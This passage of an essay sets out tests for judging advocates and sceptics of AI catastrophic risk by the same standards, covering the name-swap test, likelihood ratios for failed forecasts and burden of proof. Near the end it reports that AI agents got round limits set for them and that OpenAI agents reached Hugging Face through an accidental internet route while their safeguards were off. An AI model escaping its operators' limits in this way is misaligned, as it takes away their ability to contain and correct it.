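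Their objection to Pinker is better. "Don't build one" works only if people recognise the danger in time and every capable developer agrees to stop. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in March 2023, no leading company joined. The 2026 break-ins were the kind of visible warning this argument relies on. Employees then asked for the means to slow down, and six companies accepted voluntary controls, but none agreed to stop.

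## Apply the same tests to both sides

Yann LeCun left Meta saying that people there would rather he kept quiet about the limits of language models. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic saying that the company was gambling with our lives. A reader who fears AI may see Coxon as a whistleblower and LeCun as a man with a start-up to promote. A sceptical reader may admire LeCun's independence and dismiss Coxon as a junior employee who doesn't know enough to judge. Both readers apply a different rule to the man they agree with, probably without noticing.

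### The swap

Four steps help to catch this:

1. Write the rule without naming a side. "AI executives exaggerate the danger for money" is an accusation. "Give less weight to a statement that earns the speaker money" is a rule.
2. Decide how much the rule counts for before looking at the case, if possible as a likelihood ratio.
3. Apply it to both sides.
4. Swap the names and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, look for a difference in the evidence that explains the change. If there isn't one, give up either the rule or the verdict.

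Someone who gives up a lot to say something probably believes it, and this is a fair rule for judging both resignations. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. LeCun gave up a senior post but now runs a company worth $3 billion. Coxon therefore deserves more credit for sincerity, and would deserve just as much if he had resigned to say that AI was harmless.

This procedure is meant to catch a fault that Scott Alexander named in *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), a post on his former blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagines a "Science Czar" who reviews economic research. When economists find that the minimum wage helps, the czar asks for a stricter test of statistical significance. When they pass that test, he wants a randomised trial, and when they run one in every country in the world, he worries about unpublished results. Each request is reasonable,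 but when a team finds a statistically insignificant trend the other way in six restaurants in Ohio, the czar declares the question settled.

Someone who is equally strict about everything avoids this fault, but a consistent person can still be wrong. The post ends with a story in which the ancient philosopher Protagoras boasts that he was the only truly consistent member of a gang of cattle thieves, because he had always said that his own interests determined the truth.

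Alexander also suggests using a control group, which here means trying the same argument on another case. He would have checked a statistical argument for the Gospels by seeing if it worked equally well for Mormonism. An advocate who says we must listen because the leading experts are alarmed could try that argument on the swine flu scare of 1976, when they were unanimous and wrong. A sceptic who says we can ignore people without medical or scientific standing could try that argument on asbestos.

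The swap also raises fair questions for people who weren't asked them. Ball complains that nobody asked Evan Hubinger of Anthropic how he arrived at a chance of extinction above 10%, a figure that seemed to Ball to have no basis. LeCun should have to explain his near-zero figure too. Alexander, in his letter to Pinker, argues that nobody has a compelling reason to expect AI's progress to level off at any particular point, such as just below human ability. If so, advocates can't assume that it will level off far above human ability either.

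### Three groups, six tests

The table applies Goldman's five tests and the base rate to people who voiced concern about AI risk in 2008, to those who voice it now, and to today's sceptics. The letters stand for the four claims: (a) very capable AI within decades, (b) unintended aims, (c) possible catastrophe and (d) near-certain catastrophe.

| Test, worded for anyone | Advocates, 2008 | Advocates, 2026 | Sceptics, 2026 |
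|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: start people without standing in the field at low odds | 2% to 20% | Low odds still suit (d), much less so (c) | No discount for LeCun, some for critics from other fields |
| Arguments: do they answer the best objections? | Partly, with no good case for a sudden jump | Good on the modest version of (b), weak on (d) | Mixed: Hanson and Thorstad name the step they reject, others lean on labels |
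| Agreement: how many experts concur independently? | Very few | Over half of surveyed researchers give extinction or disempowerment at least 10% | Nearly half give it less than 10% |
| Credentials | Weak in AI | Strong: Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Strong: LeCun, Jordan |
| Interests: does the speaker gain from the statement? | Modest donations | Large for company heads and donor-funded staff, not for everyone | Large for LeCun and AI investors, not for everyone |
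| Track record | Poor on dates | Good on (a) and the modest version of (b), nothing to score on (c) or (d) | Often too pessimistic about (a), better on technical flaws, nothing to score on (c) or (d) |

Credentials and interests do little to separate the two camps of 2026. Goldman observes that both experts in a dispute often have compromising interests, and that a layperson should weigh those interests when they differ by more than a negligible amount. Dario Amodei and LeCun both run AI companies, so a reader who discounts one for that reason should also discount the other. Both camps also include people with no AI company to promote, such as Hinton and Ball.

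Sceptics are hard to fit into the base-rate row because they aren't issuing a warning. Their nearest reference class is people who call a prominent alarm false. Hansen and Tickner count 4 clear successes and 28 clear failures for such people, which would give every sceptic a starting 1-in-8 chance of being right. That would be unfair because of how the cases were selected, but the European Environment Agency's fourteen case studies have a similar defect, so anyone who rejects one list for that reason has to reject the other too.

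### The price of a failed forecast

The track-record row is the easiest to put into numbers. In the earlier example of a reader in 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky's failed and failing forecasts had a likelihood ratio of ½, which halved the odds that his warning was right. A comparable set of failures should also halve the odds that a sceptic is right.

Alexander's letter lists several of Steven Pinker's predictions about AI. In 2022 Gary Marcus noticed that language models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two trophies. Alexander expected larger models to solve such problems, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 soon did. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially", and it has improved very quickly since. Alexander traces similar doubts back to 2019.

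Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the risk from AI is serious, and takes the sceptics' main claim to be that it is not. Halving the odds that the sceptics are right then doubles the odds that the risk is serious.

| Whose failures the reader counts | Odds that the risk is serious | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1:19 | 5% |
| Only the advocates' | 1:38 | 2.6% |
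| Only the sceptics' | 2:19 | 9.5% |
| Both | 1:19 | 5% |

Counting both sets of failures brings the estimate back to where it started, while counting only one set gives either 2.6% or 9.5% from the same history. A double standard on this one row can therefore change the estimate more than threefold.

The two sets of failures may not deserve the same factor, however. Yudkowsky gave dates and called one disaster virtually certain, while Pinker mostly expressed doubts. A neutral rule charges forecasters for the confidence they stated, and a forecast from November 2026 shows how. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who sees "maybe 20%" odds that within a year misaligned AI will stop people from going about life normally. Suppose a sceptic says 1%. If the year passes peacefully, Shlegeris's weight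 relative to the sceptic's changes by a factor of

(1 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.01) = 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81.

If the disaster doesn't come, Shlegeris would lose only about a fifth of his relative weight, so a critic who declares him refuted in November 2027 will be exaggerating. Had he said 90%, he would lose about nine-tenths of it. If the disaster does come, the sceptic's relative weight falls to a twentieth of its earlier value. Shlegeris's losses would add up if he kept repeating the forecast. Ten peaceful years in a row, with the same two forecasts each year, would reduce his relative weight to about 12% of what it was.

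Pinker holds Alexander to the scenario *AI 2027*. He notes that 2027, which its authors called their single most likely year, was only about six weeks away when he was writing, though he acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario's catastrophe comes in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute that part. According to Wennerberg, the group behind the scenario now expects that sometime in 2027 an AI will be able to match an AI company's researchers. If that doesn't happen, the group's members should lose some credibility.

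Geoffrey Hinton's failed predictions should count against him too. The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026) recalls that in 2016 he said nobody should train any more radiologists, because their work would disappear by 2021. The post blames the error on Hinton's ignorance of what radiologists do besides reading images, and argues that his warnings about AI also go beyond his expertise. This is a good reason to give him less weight on (c). But the post finds Jensen Huang's answers on the same subject "very reasonable". Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies run on, and he has no more expertise in human extinction than Hinton has.

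### Double standards on the record

To show that someone has a double standard, we need two statements from the same person or organisation. They should also have dates, because people are allowed to change their minds.

In a single email in January 2019, Pinker criticised appeals to authority and then made one himself. He was answering a hostile article by Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) records his complaint that Torres had no defence against his arguments, "just appeals to the authority of the people he agrees with". Pinker then wrote that the threat from AI was "dismissed by most AI researchers" and pointed to a list and a survey in his book. His own appeal to authority was doubtful, given the median answer of 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 survey.

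Torres also appealed to authority. In a detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter on existential threats, Torres objected that Pinker hardly cited any scholars of existential risk, and recommended seeking "the advice of actual experts". That field attracts people who worry about such risks, so Torres and Pinker had each chosen experts likely to agree with them. A reader can avoid this by deciding which field is relevant before finding out what its members think.

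Pinker's email also said that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning about AI, and that the book threatened that career. Seven years later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker wrote that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person". His earlier remark breaks that rule, though he may have come to regret it.

Alexander had provoked the open letter by accusing Pinker of spreading "dirty" attacks on the sex lives and lifestyles of people worried about AI. In his reply, Alexander said he would move on to "directly impugning your honor". He can say that he was attacking what Pinker had published, which is a real difference, but readers who dislike personal attacks won't think either man set a good example.

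Alexander breaks his own 2014 rule more clearly when he writes about money. His October 2026 article defends Amodei against suspicions about money, but it introduces LeCun in brackets as someone who "runs a $3 billion AI company, and says he isn't worried". LeCun, like Amodei, held his view before his company existed. Alexander doesn't say that money explains LeCun's view, but he gives readers little other explanation for it.

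LeCun comes closest to citing experts when they were calm and dismissing them once they were alarmed. In spring 2023 he called it a "simple fact" that the people terrified of general AI were rarely the people who built AI models. By July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees had signed the letter about losing control of AI, and LeCun was describing people who expect language models to reach superintelligence as hypnotised. That remark doesn't fit the pattern exactly, because it was about what language models can achieve, not about danger. But he shouldn't treat AI builders' opinions as important evidence only when they support him.

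Ball's case is milder. In October he thought it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had set off the panic, and wrote that Coxon and Hubinger might be "mere foot soldiers". In September he had been unimpressed by Hinton's Nobel prize, partly because Hinton's claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. Anyone who finds witnesses less credible because they are junior has to find senior ones more credible. Ball could answer that rank should not count at all, and he is fair in one respect, since he is equally unimpressed when Demis Hassabis, also a Nobel laureate, predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so.

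Some apparent double standards disappear when we check who was speaking:

- **Money.** Johnston asked "Who is behind the AI safety backlash?" and Talking Points Memo asked "Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?" The titles are near mirror images, but different people wrote them. Johnston also grants that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.
- **Industry experience.** Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, presents a sceptic's long career in AI as a reason to listen to him, whereas Ball thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable. The two sceptics disagree with each other, and neither contradicts themselves.
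- **Credentials.** In the 2000s Yudkowsky asked readers to judge his arguments although he had no degree. In 2026 Alexander cites Hinton's and Bengio's Turing Award. That would be inconsistent if one person had told readers to ignore credentials and then relied on them, but Alexander was already citing Stuart Russell's standing in 2020.

A rule about tone fails in a different way. Wennerberg accepts that safety researchers believe their warnings, but finds it unsettling that they discuss the apocalypse so calmly. He finds activists who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates more relatable, though they seem to him "a little bit mad". Such impressions may be some evidence of sincerity, but a reader who distrusts people for sounding either calm or frightened is no longer using tone as evidence, because both tones lead to the same verdict.

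### When unequal treatment is fair

People who hold the two sides to different standards often have a reason. One is that the stakes are higher on one side. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, grant that Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing a slowdown, but warn that dismissing the danger can be catastrophic. This is a good reason to take precautions, though it adds nothing to the probability. A precaution is worth its cost when

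*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause, *r* is the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and *C* is what the precaution costs. The stakes are *L*. Raising *L* lowers the value of *p* at which we should act, but *p* itself stays where the evidence put it. The table sets *L* at 1,000,000 units, and its other figures are also invented.

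| Proposal | Cost *C* | Share of risk removed *r* | Worth it if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Audits and safety rules | 5,000 | 10% | 5% |
| Halt to the most advanced AI | 100,000 | 50% | 20% |

Someone who puts *p* at 6% should support the research and the rules but oppose the halt. If the loss were ten times as large, each threshold would be a tenth as high and the halt would be worthwhile too, although nobody would have learned anything new about AI.

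The stakes argument has to work for sceptics as well. Someone who opposes a halt can include in *C* the people whom AI-designed medicines might have saved. If Hassabis is right about disease, that number is enormous. But Ball reports that drug developers are incredulous, and the size of a promised benefit doesn't make it more likely.

The table also shows that the burden of proof should depend on what somebody proposes to do. This applies both when advocates say that companies must prove their systems safe and when sceptics say that people who predict the end of the world must prove it, as each often does. A neutral rule is that people who want to impose a loss or a danger on others need stronger evidence as that loss or danger grows, especially if nobody could undo it. Under this rule, a proposal to fund a few researchers needs very little evidence, while a proposal to halt an industry needs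 much more.

The rule also applies to building AI. A company that wants to create a system more capable than people is proposing something that could harm everyone, so it can't treat its plans as the default and leave all the proof to its critics. It has less to prove for an ordinary chatbot, because people can notice and correct the chatbot's failures. Unequal treatment is therefore justified for proposals of different sizes, but not as a way to give every sceptic, or every advocate, the benefit of the doubt.

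The third defence is new evidence, the only one of the three that can justify changing whom we believe. Readers should trust advocates more on (c) than they did in 2008, because well-qualified people have since examined the question and come to share the worry, and because AI agents have got round the limits people set for them. This conclusion comes from applying the same rules to new facts. Those facts support (d) much less, because it has gained few qualified supporters and passed no test of its own.

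Anyone who uses this defence has to give evidence for it beyond the fact that the experts now disagree with them. Suppose a sceptic counts only unworried experts and dismisses the rest as captured or hypnotised. The remaining experts will all be unworried whether or not AI is dangerous, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. The same is true if an advocate counts only worried experts and dismisses the rest as paid by industry. Pinker relied on a survey in 2019, so he should now either give some weight to the 2024 survey or explain what flaw it has that his didn't. Advocates who cite the 2024 survey should do the same if a later one shows less concern.

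One piece of evidence can also count against both sides. In 2019 Pinker argued that nobody would build a powerful AI without obvious safeguards, since even his food processor has a safety guard. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell on how OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026. The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and engineers had accidentally left it a route to the internet. Ball argues from this that the AI was never out of control, because its operators could have switched it off if they had been paying attention. That weakens the incident as evidence that people can't contain such systems. It also weakens Pinker's argument, because a leading AI company ran a model without its usual safeguards while nobody was watching.
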